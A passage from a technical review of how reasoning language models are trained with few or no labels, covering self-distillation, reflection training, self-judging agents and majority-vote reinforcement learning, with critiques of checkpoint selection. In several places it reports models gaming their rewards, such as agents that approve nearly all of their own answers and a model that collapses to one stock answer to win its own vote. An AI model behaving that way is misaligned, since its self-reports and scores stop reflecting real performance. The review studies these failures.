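This is positive when the teacher rates the token more highly than the student does, and negative when it rates the token lower. With a cap ε, the loss becomes

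loss = Σ min( c(v), ε )

A contribution above the cap counts as the constant ε, so small changes to the student no longer affect it. Negative contributions never reach the cap. The cap therefore removes the gradient for many of the tokens whose probability most needs to rise to match the teacher, but keeps it for those whose probability needs to fall. Since S(v) is in the denominator, the student can lower the loss by making the tokens in this second group more probable.

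The paper proves that each update is the same as ordinary training towards a different target. If C is the teacher's total probability on the capped tokens, then

target(v) = C · S(v) for a capped token

target(v) = T(v) + C · S(v) for any other token

In the pencil problem, the teacher gave "84" a probability of 0.9 and "74" a probability of 0.1, while the student gave each 0.5. The contributions are +0.53 and −0.16, so any cap below 0.53 applies to "84" and makes C equal to 0.9. The target for "84" is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the target for "74" is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Training towards these targets raises the student's probability for "74", the wrong answer, even though the teacher gave "84" a much higher probability. If training continued at this position alone, the student's probability for "74" would approach 1.

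The effect depends on the size of the cap. The paper used one ten-millionth, which affects practically every token the teacher prefers. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05, as did Qiu and Agarwal, and that cap leaves the teacher's weaker preferences intact. The reversal therefore may not drive every OPSD result.

In the paper's experiments without the cap, Qwen3-1.7B moved closer to the teacher and wrote shorter answers, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With the cap, Qwen3-8B moved away from the teacher and more than doubled the length of its answers, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

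The paper then made the reversal deliberate. Its method, Teacher Reversal Alignment (TRA), trains the student towards

target(v) ∝ S(v)² / T(v)

Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.2 at some point, and the teacher gives it 0.1 because it has read the solution. If one other token has all the remaining probability, the new target for "wait" is 0.36. This target makes the student more likely to stop and check at a point where the teacher is less likely to.

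With a gentler version of this target, Qwen3-4B rose from 23.1% to 67.1% on the 2024 AIME, and Qwen3-8B rose from 27.1% to 73.8%. Irrelevant solutions worked nearly as well with the original target, giving 60.4% and 71.5% after 30 steps. Relevant and irrelevant solutions also affected the teacher similarly. Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both, more than 91% changed in the same direction.

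These gains look less remarkable beside the models' scores in their ordinary thinking mode, which the paper kept off throughout. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.0% and 75.3% for the untrained 4B and 8B models on the same competition, almost certainly with thinking mode on. Training with TRA brought the models close to these scores but not quite up to them, while thinking mode requires only a setting in the prompt.

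A very small cap could also explain an odd result from Ichihara and colleagues. When the 4B teacher was given only the problem, with thinking mode off for both copies, the student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. The two copies started out identical, so the student should have had almost nothing to learn. Perhaps the cap amplified small rounding differences between them.

Moving away from the teacher isn't generally good for a model, either. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) compares four pairs of runs with and without clipping, starting from a score of 72.7%. After 200 steps, the clipped run scored lower in three pairs. In one of them it finished at 53.3%, against 66.1% without clipping, and a quarter of its answers ended in a loop of repeated text. In the fourth pair, both runs collapsed to 3% or less. A model that starts at 72.7% probably has much less to gain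 from longer answers than one that starts at 26%.

### Losing the word "wait"

Giving the teacher the solution makes it less likely to express doubt. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* measured this on tokens the student had written and found that the solution cut the teacher's probability of "wait" to roughly a third of its former value on average. "Check" and "but" also became less likely. A student trained to imitate this teacher learns to express less doubt without having the solution that justified the teacher's confidence.

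*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) identifies this loss as a cause of harm and warns that it may lead models to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that normally reason at length. Robert and Qader cite losses of up to 17% for these models.

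There is direct evidence that expressions of uncertainty help models solve problems. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) trained four models, each on 800 of its own solutions written with such expressions suppressed. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.7% to 3.3%. The other two models also got worse. Qwen3-8B-Base solved only four fewer problems, but a decline in all four models is hard to dismiss.

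Zhang and colleagues tested whether the loss of words such as "wait" explains the damage in OPSD. They had the student practise with thinking mode on, which produced much longer attempts. The same teacher and references that had improved students trained on short attempts made students trained on these longer attempts worse. The teacher lowered the probability of these words in both cases, so that alone can't explain why one group improved and the other declined.

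Zhang and colleagues then removed the training loss at words like "wait" when students practised on short attempts. Accuracy didn't improve, and the students used the words about as often as before. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that the penalty on "wait" itself causes the harm. But they point out that removing a penalty is different from encouraging the student to reconsider.

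Longer answers don't guarantee better reasoning either. When the TRA teacher was given only the final answer, and it matched the student's, Qwen3-1.7B's responses grew from 3,900 to 32,700 tokens. Its best score was 16.3%, compared with 39.6% when the teacher was given full solutions. Seeing the answer mainly changed where the teacher predicted the text would end, and had much less effect on words such as "wait". The student therefore learned to keep writing without necessarily checking its work.

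### When the content does help

Qiu and Agarwal also tested Purified OPSD, a method that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. Teacher and student both had thinking mode on, so a teacher without a solution would have provided no training signal. After 100 steps, Purified OPSD raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points across the three Qwen3 sizes, while standard OPSD lowered them by 1.9 to 3.6. A solution in the teacher's prompt can therefore help a student that already thinks at length, although a solution to a different problem might have helped too.

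How the solution reaches the teacher may matter more than how complete it is. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter critic read the reference solution and the student's attempt. The critic copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty ones, staying as close to the attempt as possible. The teacher then read this corrected version instead of the reference.

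On thirty test problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached an Avg@12 of 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. Kara and Ersoy explain that a reference solution has its own approach and wording, so the teacher marks down even correct steps that are phrased differently, whereas with the critique it mostly marks down mistakes. Both teachers had thinking mode on, so that can't explain the five-point gap between them. But the critic is much larger than the student and may have contributed knowledge of its own. Kara and Ersoy also used the same thirty test problems to choose the best checkpoint for each method.

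Short hints can work as well as full solutions. Tian and colleagues gave the teacher the full solution, the name of a strategy, a general way of viewing the problem, its category, or only its answer. At 4B, the average of the best scores on three competitions was 63.4% with the full solution, 64.8% with the general view and 63.6% with the answer. At 8B, the named strategy was best, with 68.2% against 66.7% for the full solution. At 1.7B, the full solution was best, but the category was only 0.3 points behind. The category averaged 18 tokens and the solution 657. If a category works almost as well as a full solution, the student is probably learning very little of the derivation.

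The strongest evidence that content matters comes from agents, which take a series of actions in an environment. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information on household tasks, tasks in simulated apps, and customer service for a shop. Students usually learned more from records of successful attempts than from summaries or checklists. The model that wrote the hints also mattered. On the household tasks, a 4B student trained with hints from GLM-5.2 scored up to 36 points higher than one trained with the same kind of hint from Qwen3.7-Plus.

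A gap that large is hard to attribute to extra text alone. Agents may also have more to learn from a record of someone else's success than models solving mathematics problems do. The record can show how an environment behaves, which carries over to new tasks, whereas a mathematics solution mostly describes one problem. Even among the agents, the student that already reasoned at length benefited less reliably, and the more detailed records lowered its performance on customer service tasks.

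Zou and colleagues found that a teacher's success can be a poor predictor of how well its student will perform. On the household tasks, the teacher could copy the last action from the record without going through the earlier steps. In customer service, it could take the answer from the record without updating the shop's database. For two of the three students on the household tasks, information that helped the teacher more tended to produce a weaker student.

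A better predictor was how much more the information lowered the probability of the student's tokens at actual mistakes than at comparable steps elsewhere. This measure rose with the student's final score in all nine combinations of model and task, though in some the relationship was very weak. This result is consistent with Kara and Ersoy's explanation of why their critique worked, and with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that a full solution doesn't reliably help the teacher find errors.

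### Choosing when to stop

Even a run with no reference depends on labels if researchers pick its checkpoint by test score. Tian and colleagues describe this as the original OPSD convention, which reports each competition's score from whichever checkpoint did best on it. The average of these scores may not be one that any single checkpoint achieved.

In the OPSD run described in the first section, Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 43.9% and finished at 41.1%. Robert and Qader report that it started at 36.7%, so it had gained 7.2 points at its best checkpoint and 4.4 by the end of training. Nearly two fifths of the peak gain therefore depends on stopping at the best checkpoint.

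Chance alone can produce a difference of this size. Ichihara and colleagues put the sampling error of a comparable score at 0.77 points with 48 answers per problem, which implies about 1.5 points with the usual 12. The highest of eight independent measurements is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true value, so picking the best of eight equally good checkpoints would add about 2.2 points to the reported score. The untrained model's score isn't inflated this way, because researchers normally measure it once.

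Picking checkpoints the same way for every method cancels some of the bias. Tian and colleagues also trained three of their conditions three times each. At 4B and 8B, the general view and the category still beat the full solution on average, including under two rules that don't select a checkpoint. These results make the advantage over the full solution more credible than the peak scores alone would.

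The choice of checkpoint matters most when performance rises and then falls. One of the clipped runs in *When Clipping Reverses Correction* climbed from 72.7% to 75.6% by step 50, then dropped to 53.3% by step 200, so the same run shows a gain of about three points or a loss of about nineteen, depending on the checkpoint. With the original TRA target, Qwen3-8B peaked at 62.9% at step 40, and by step 60 all three models scored zero because every answer reached the length limit. A developer without labels could have seen the answers getting longer, but their length wouldn't have shown that step 40 was the best place to stop.

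The paper selected checkpoints from the gentler TRA runs using the 2024 AIME, then tested them on six other benchmarks, where they beat the untrained models every time. Those six scores don't have the same selection bias, but the method still needed a labelled competition to determine when to stop training.

Selecting checkpoints on separate problems protects the test score, but it can still mislead researchers about what caused a gain. Zhang and colleagues used a development set of 192 problems to choose checkpoints for students that practised with thinking mode on. Applying the loss to more of each long attempt seemed to add about four points, but the selected checkpoints came from step 25 for the new versions and step 50 for the original. When they compared all the versions at step 25, the advantage was less than one point.

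## Training the reflection itself: from pass-or-fail signals to no reward

On-policy self-distillation starts from a solution someone else wrote. Other designs start from the model's own account of its attempt and train the model to write better accounts or judge itself more accurately. Some need a verdict on every attempt, some need verdicts for only part of the training, and some need no reward. But a design without rewards can still depend on labels, for example if it learns from expert demonstrations.

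### Rewarding a reflection when the retry succeeds

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to write more useful reflections.

1. The model attempts a task, and a verifier marks the attempt right or wrong.
2. If the attempt is wrong, the program tells the model so and asks for a short explanation that will help it do better.
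3. The model tries again with its explanation in the prompt.
4. If the second attempt passes, GRPO rewards the tokens of the explanation. Every other token gets an advantage of zero, including the tokens of the correct answer.

The last step is meant to teach the model to reflect in general and not just to perform one task.

The experiments used two tasks. In function calling, the model chooses from an average of 2.8 software tools and fills in the parameters, and the verifier requires an exact match with the call recorded in the dataset. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23 with 4 × (23 × 4 − 73). The Countdown verifier only evaluates the equation, so it needs no reference answer, and a user could run it too.

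| Task and model | Before training: first try | Before training: with retry | After training: first try | After training: with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Function calling, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Function calling, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
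| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 |

Scores are percentages of test problems solved. Bensal and colleagues describe the procedure as "guaranteed to improve or maintain performance" because it retries only failures, but retrying only failures is oracle stopping again. A user couldn't reproduce the retry scores for function calling, but those for Countdown are fair.

The first-try scores don't have this problem, and they improved by an average of about 8 points on function calling and 12 on Countdown. The paper's own averages, 9 and 16 points, are gains in the scores that include a retry. Its claim that a trained 7B model beats an untrained 72B model from the same family also depends on the retry. On function calling, the 7B model scored 77.3% and the 72B model 76.6% with a retry, but without one the 7B model scored 72.2% and the 72B model 73.7%.

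It's less clear that the models learned to reflect. A reflection can contain a solution to the task, so rewarding only its tokens may still teach the task directly. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training improved the models' reasoning in general, but scores on four other benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, hardly changed. They present the stable scores as evidence that the models forgot little, but the scores also count against a general improvement. The main comparison leaves out ordinary GRPO on the first answer and a retry without a reflection, either of which would have helped isolate what the reflection contributed.

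The function-calling version meets only the weakest of the three grades, since the model never sees the reference answer but the verifier uses it. Countdown meets the middle grade because its loop uses nothing from a reference answer. In both tasks, the researchers also used the verifier to select the training problems, keeping those that the model had failed at least once in up to 64 attempts. They chose the prompt formats that gave each model family its best score before training.

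### How much a pass-or-fail bit reveals

Learning that an answer is wrong helps more when there are few alternatives. If n answers are equally likely, ruling one out provides

log₂( n / (n − 1) ) bits

where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

| Possible answers | Information in "wrong" | Chance that a random new guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 100% |
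| 4 | 0.42 bits | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 bits | 0.1% |

With n possible answers, a verdict of "right" provides log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 answers, because the attempt that passed contains the answer. The average over both verdicts can't exceed one bit, but a training method that reinforces passing attempts uses the rare, informative "right" verdicts. A grading program can therefore hide the reference answer and still lead the model to any answer it sometimes guesses.

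The number of possible answers can also understate what "wrong" gives away, because a model usually considers only a few of them. Suppose it gives the correct answer with probability p and a particular wrong answer with probability x. If it gives that wrong answer, learns that it is wrong and rules it out, its chance of being right next time is

p / (1 − x)

In the pencil problem, two of the four attempts ended in 45 and one in the correct answer, 55. If we treat these shares as probabilities, ruling out 45 raises the chance of 55 from 25% to 50%, even if the model doesn't understand its mistake. A control in which the model is told only that it failed would measure this effect, as the Retry agent did in Renze and Guven's experiment.

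In function calling, the model has few alternatives only when it chooses a tool. After training, Qwen2-1.5B chose the wrong tool on 21.3% of first tries, down from 33.9%, while its rate of parameter errors stayed at 25.3%. Most of its improvement therefore came in tool choice, as we'd expect if models learn most from verdicts when there are few alternatives. However, choosing a tool may simply be easier to learn than filling in parameters.

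Training also provides many pass-or-fail verdicts per problem. The function-calling run for Llama-3.1-8B used 100 steps of 256 failures each but fewer than 2,000 different queries, an average of more than twelve failures per query. None of this invalidates a first-try score on new problems, but "binary feedback" poorly describes how much the model learned from the labels.

### Rewarding an agent for judging itself correctly

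A model that could judge its own answers reliably might keep improving after the labels ran out. Zhu (2026) tested this in *Closing the Reflection Gap* on agents that answer questions by writing SQL database queries. The agent sees the query's result and then states whether its answer is right. In the multi-turn version, it can revise the query over up to six turns.

The untrained agents were poor at judging their own answers, even after seeing the results. In the multi-turn version, 54.3% of the answers that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B flagged as wrong were actually right. Ordinary GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 68.7% to 75.1% but reduced this share only to 44.4%. Zhu calls this the reflection gap and attributes it to the reward, which depends only on the answer, so an agent that gives a wrong answer and admits it is penalized as much as one that insists the answer is right.

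Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a small bonus:

reward = correct + α · match

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Match" is 1 if the agent's verdict agrees with the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The coefficient α is 0.1 for the first two thirds of training and 0 after that.

Suppose the agent correctly flags one of the three wrong answers to the pencil problem and approves the other three answers. The rewards are 1.1 for the right answer, 0.1 for the flagged one, and 0 for the other two. The flagged answer gets an advantage of about −0.43, and the two it wrongly approved get −0.65. Admitting the mistake therefore reduces the penalty without removing it. If all four answers are wrong and the agent admits only one, that attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the small bonus has as much influence in this group as a correct answer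 normally would.

The bonus reduced the share of flagged answers that were right to 7.7%, and accuracy rose to 76.5%. But the published rates imply that the 7B agent now flagged fewer than 2% of its answers, although 23.5% were wrong. It caught only about 7% of its errors, compared with about 15% after ordinary GRPO. This may be because, in groups where every answer is right, the bonus encourages only approval. The smaller 3B agent did better in the single-turn version, catching 30.2% of its errors after the best version of RefGRPO, compared with 26.3% after ordinary GRPO.

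For the label-free phase, Zhu started from a checkpoint of this 3B agent saved before accuracy had levelled off, and replaced the true outcome with the agent's own verdict as the reward. The loss covered only the tokens used to solve the task, so it did not directly train the agent to approve its answers. After two passes through the training data, average accuracy on five benchmarks had risen from 67.1% to 69.9%. The same procedure raised an agent trained with ordinary GRPO from 68.3% to 68.8%. RefGRPO with labels throughout reached 70.2% after six passes.

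The agent trained with ordinary GRPO soon approved nearly every answer, even though the loss excluded the verdict tokens. The rewards within each group became almost identical, which left the agent little to learn from. The same weights produce both the answer and the verdict, and training favours answers that get approved. The RefGRPO agent approved about 83% of its answers. Since fewer than 70% were right, at least 13 in every 100 attempts were wrong but still rewarded.

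We don't know how long the gain would last. The phase was short, and it began from a checkpoint that still had room to improve. One benchmark rose 6.3 points, while the other four rose an average of 2.0. Comparing a longer run with continued training on true outcomes from the same checkpoint would show whether the wrongly approved answers eventually do harm.

The first phase of RefGRPO meets the weakest grade. The second phase meets the middle grade on its own, but the agent had already learned to judge itself from labelled outcomes. Finding a checkpoint before the plateau also presumably required measuring accuracy. The result is therefore evidence that an agent can keep improving for a while without labels once labels have taught it to judge its work.

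*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards an agent for predicting whether it succeeded, but multiplies that reward by the task reward. If a failed attempt scores zero, recognising the failure earns nothing. In another version, the program tells the agent the outcome before the agent reflects, and also shows it an earlier attempt with the opposite outcome. Both versions keep the task reward, so they meet only the weakest grade.

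### Training on the account alone

Light and colleagues removed the reward from training. Their method, Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), has Qwen3.5-4B try to fix a bug in a software project and then write four short accounts of the attempt. The model trains only on the words of those accounts. In one failed attempt, it renamed a parameter in one function because the name clashed with a user's data, but missed the same clash in another function. The account recommends checking related functions in similar cases.

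In the standard version, the model writes the account with the outcome in its prompt. The prompt contains the task, a summary of the attempt, the submitted code, the final verdict and up to 3,000 characters of output from the grading tests. That output can reveal much more than pass or fail, such as which tests failed. The paper's abstract describes the main result as achieved "without using a verifier", but the run behind that result included the verdict in the prompt. The description is true only in the sense that the training loss uses no reward.

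A separate control, the version without the verdict mentioned in the first section, tied with the standard version on SWE-bench Verified. But it also left out the separate task description, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verdict's effect. The standard error of a score on 500 tasks is about two points, so the tie doesn't rule out a small benefit from the verdict.

Several other runs help to show where ROFT's gain came from.

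| What the model trained on | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.2 |
| Its own attempts, right or wrong | 47.0 |
| Accounts of its new attempts, written by a frozen copy of the original model | 47.4 |
| A fixed set of accounts of the original model's attempts | 48.0 |
| Ordinary attempts, with GRPO rewards | 48.0 |
| Its own new accounts, with the verdict | 49.2 |
| Its own new accounts, without the verdict | 49.2 |

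Training the model on its own unselected attempts, without explanations or verdicts, raised its score by 2.8 points, compared with 5.0 for ROFT. That run used a fixed set of attempts, so the closest comparison is the run with a fixed set of explanations, which solved only five more tasks. This is weak evidence that training on explanations of attempts helps more than training on the attempts themselves.

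Light and colleagues found more support for the explanations when they checked which steps in recorded attempts became more probable after training. A stronger model had labelled the steps as correct or incorrect. ROFT raised the probability of 32.4% of the correct steps and 21.2% of the incorrect ones. The figures for GRPO were 44.1% and 45.3%, so it barely distinguished between them. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, ROFT solved 29.0% and GRPO 25.3%, although the abstract gives ROFT's score as 26.8%.

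The paper also reports that ROFT can learn tasks the original model never solved. For each of two tasks with no successes in 64 attempts, training on that task alone for 40 updates raised the success rate, to 1.75% on the first and 3.29% on the second. But a model with a 4% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so the initial failures don't prove that the original model couldn't solve these tasks. The second task's rate rose further, to 4.49% after 60 updates, which is better evidence of learning. However, the standard prompt includes output from the grading tests, and these runs measured success on the same task they trained on, so information from the grader could have reached the scored attempts through the accounts.

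ROFT meets only the weakest grade when it uses the verdict, but its training comes close to the strictest grade when the verdict is removed. Even then, the researchers used verdicts to select the 767 training tasks, keeping only those on which the original model both succeeded and failed in three attempts. They did this to help GRPO, which needs mixed outcomes, and ROFT may work without this selection.

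Labels would also help a developer decide when to stop training. In the standard run, the average reward on training tasks peaked at 0.563 near update 18 and fell to 0.483 by update 40. ROFT recorded this reward but did not train on it. A developer without labels would not have seen the fall, though the accounts also became less varied, which might have served as a warning.

### Expert demonstrations in place of rewards

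*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Meta and Ohio State University, 2025) also trains agents without rewards. It starts from demonstrations, which record what an expert did at each step of a task. At each step, the agent proposes other actions, and the program carries them out and records the results. The agent then reads the expert's action, the alternatives and all their results, and explains why the expert's action was best. Training teaches it to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

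For example, a customer wants a blue shirt for at most $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the agent proposes a red one for $30. The explanation can be that the red shirt is over budget, a lesson that applies to other products too.

The expert's action is a label in this design. It tells the agent what to do at every step, though it isn't a final answer. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, the researchers sampled eight alternatives to the expert's action at each step, so there were at least nine possible actions. If nine are equally likely, identifying the expert's action provides about 3.2 bits per step, while a pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit on average for the whole attempt.

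The prompt also asks the agent to justify an action already identified as correct. Lee and colleagues found that training models on mathematical reasoning produced by a similar instruction harmed them. Results for Llama-3.1-8B show the same danger here and a way to avoid it. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Training | WebShop, % | ALFWorld, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Imitating the expert | 47.3 | 80.5 |
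| Explaining the expert's actions without trying alternatives | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Explaining them after seeing the results of alternatives | 58.2 | 85.2 |
| Predicting the results of actions, then imitating the expert | 58.6 | 85.9 |

The agent did worse than plain imitation when its explanations were based only on the expert's choice, but better when they could refer to the results of other actions, even though the expert's choice was equally visible in both cases. The results themselves seem to account for much of the gain, because the agent improved as much when it predicted them without writing any explanations (last row). Explanations were more useful in TravelPlanner, where the agent plans trips under several constraints. Imitation scored 17.2%, prediction followed by imitation 25.0%, and explanation 32.2%.

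Demonstrations still account for most of the WebShop score, since imitation alone took the agent from zero to 47.3%. However, early experience reduced the number needed, and with an eighth of the demonstrations it did better on WebShop than imitation did with the full set. People don't have to write all the demonstrations either, since the researchers used language models to help generate them for four of the eight environments.

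Labels also influenced how long training ran. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of training steps partly by how well the imitation baseline performed on validation tasks, and used the same number for their own methods. For WebShop's explanations, they kept only demonstrations that completed the task in fewer than 15 steps.

Early experience uses no reward, but its explanation method doesn't meet even the weakest grade if we count the expert's actions as reference answers, because the agent reads those actions while it writes its explanations. The method's test scores are still valid, since the trained agent acts without demonstrations, but they measure how much an agent can learn from an expert's labels and its own experiments together.

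## Reinforcement learning on the model's own majority vote

Pass-or-fail verdicts and expert demonstrations both require someone who knows what a good answer looks like. In 2025, two groups replaced that person with a vote among the model's own answers. Nothing in the loop comes from a reference answer, so it meets the middle grade described in the first section. Accuracy at first rose quickly, sometimes as fast as with real labels. In longer runs the models became more consistent but less accurate, and later experiments cast doubt on how much of the early gain came from the votes.

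### Votes as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, keeps GRPO and changes only the source of the reward.

1. The model writes 64 answers to a problem.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO trains the model on 32 of the attempts, and the updated model votes afresh the next time the problem comes up.

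*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly the same procedure. The main difference is that Zuo and colleagues trained on the questions from their test benchmark, without the answers, while Shafayat and colleagues trained mostly on separate problems.

### What a vote can and cannot fix

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and five independent answers vote. The vote is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

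10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each vote is independently correct with probability p = 0.6, a majority of five votes is correct with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68%. At p = 0.4, the probability is 32%. Voting therefore helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on questions it usually gets wrong. With 65 votes, the probabilities are about 95% and 5%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, when there are two possible answers, a majority vote over m samples fails to pick the model's most likely answer with probability at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. This bound shrinks quickly as m grows, but extra votes don't reduce the share of questions on which the most likely answer is wrong. A wrong answer with strong support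 looks exactly like a right one, so identifying it generally takes outside information.

Training then strengthens whichever answer won. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives the share of attempts that would agree with the majority after one complete update:

new share = share · e^(1/β) / (share · e^(1/β) + 1 − share)

Here β is the weight of a KL penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, a share of 0.6 grows to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. A real training step moves the share in the same direction, but less far. The formula doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer that starts with 60% of the votes grows just as fast as a right one.

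### Early gains

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The model's score fell slightly on GPQA's science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, from 26.8% to 35.0% on average over these three benchmarks and AMC, another set of competition problems.

On AMC, a smaller Qwen model finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy, which one would expect to be the ceiling because the model trains on its majority vote. The proof that the winning answer's share converges to 1 assumes that the winner never changes, but if that had held on AMC, accuracy on the same questions could not have climbed so far. Some winners must have changed from wrong to right. This is possible because all the questions share one set of weights,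 so training on one can improve the model's answers to others.

Zuo and colleagues also asked how training could work on the AIME, where only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were correct. They point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct. In the pencil problem, the four attempts ended in 55, 45, 45 and 113. The vote wrongly picks 45, but the attempt that ended in 113 still correctly gets a reward of zero, which they call a "lucky hit". Lucky hits are common when the model's errors are scattered, and on the AIME the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all answers.

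The 92% is only about five points higher than the accuracy of giving every attempt a zero. The untrained model got about 87% of its AIME attempts wrong, so all-zero rewards would have been right about 87% of the time, but they would have taught the model nothing because GRPO needs some attempts to score higher than others. Whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every attempt that earns a 1 is wrong too.

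Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, using either majority votes or real labels, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. With both training sets, the best scores from votes essentially matched those from labels. When the model trained on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy with votes rose as fast as with labels for a while, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed, while the run with real labels kept improving.

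### Agreement without accuracy

The surest way for a model to match its own majority vote is to give the same answer every time. After the collapse on DAPO, the model did almost this, writing essentially random tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the problem. The vote-based reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as test accuracy fell.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop early, using a labelled validation set of 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. The second was to use the original model's majority votes as pseudo-labels for the whole run, so that training couldn't change the targets. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the share of correct attempts, which requires labels, or by the size of the majority, which doesn't. The fixed pseudo-labels and the easy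 problems both kept training stable for much longer.

Stable training can still produce only a small gain, though. *RESTRAIN* compared these methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 38.0% over six benchmarks before training. TTRL raised the average to 42.2%, training on easy problems to 42.8% and fixed votes to 43.1%. Training with real labels raised it to 51.4%.

Other fixes target the votes most likely to mislead. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers per problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency could be either, and supplied a large part of the false rewards. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats an answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement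 Learning* (2026) corrects popular wrong answers with tool checks, which bring in evidence from outside the model.

### What predicts collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, some based on votes and others on confidence. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, nearly every combination of settings led to the same rise and fall, and even the most stable runs collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The symptoms varied, with some confidence-based rewards producing ever shorter answers and others producing text padded with repetition.

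The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH problems, rewarding low uncertainty. Training changed the correctness of the model's most probable answer on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was right.

In runs of 600 steps, the model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The paper's explanation is that a model can settle on an answer to each of a few problems without changing much else, whereas training on thousands pushes it towards one habit that wins the majority vote on every problem. In support of this, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was half as large in the run with 32 problems as in the run with 512. The effect of problem count helps explain why training on a small test set, such as the 30 questions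 of an AIME, did not end in collapse.

In the same paper, the researchers also picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, and training on them still raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME. This result is harder to explain, because the improvement can't have come from correct pseudo-labels. Perhaps becoming more decisive helps the model on problems it nearly solves.

Models differ in how many steps they last before collapse, and the paper proposes using this number to test whether a model will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning with labels. OLMo-2-7B collapsed after 34 steps, Llama-3.1-8B after 40 and Qwen3-8B-Base after 383. Training with labels raised their 2024 AIME scores by 0.4, 1.0 and 17.1 points, respectively. Across seven models, each gained at least as much from labels as those that collapsed sooner. The test used less than a fifth as many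 tokens as a full training run. Five of the seven are Qwen models, so it is unclear how well the test ranks models from other families.

The paper also says the test requires no ground-truth labels, but it defines collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote-based rewards match the rewards the reference answers would give. A developer without reference answers couldn't compute that figure and would have to watch for a substitute, such as a sudden jump in agreement.

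Instead of basing rewards on confidence, the researchers had models check their own equations in Countdown, the game of reaching a target number. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of problems the model solved correctly kept rising. Checking an equation is much easier than finding one, which is not true of every task.

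### RESTRAIN: a weight for every answer

*RESTRAIN* keeps the vote but trusts it less. It changes GRPO in three ways.

1. Every answer the model gave serves as a pseudo-label, with a weight that grows with its share of the vote.
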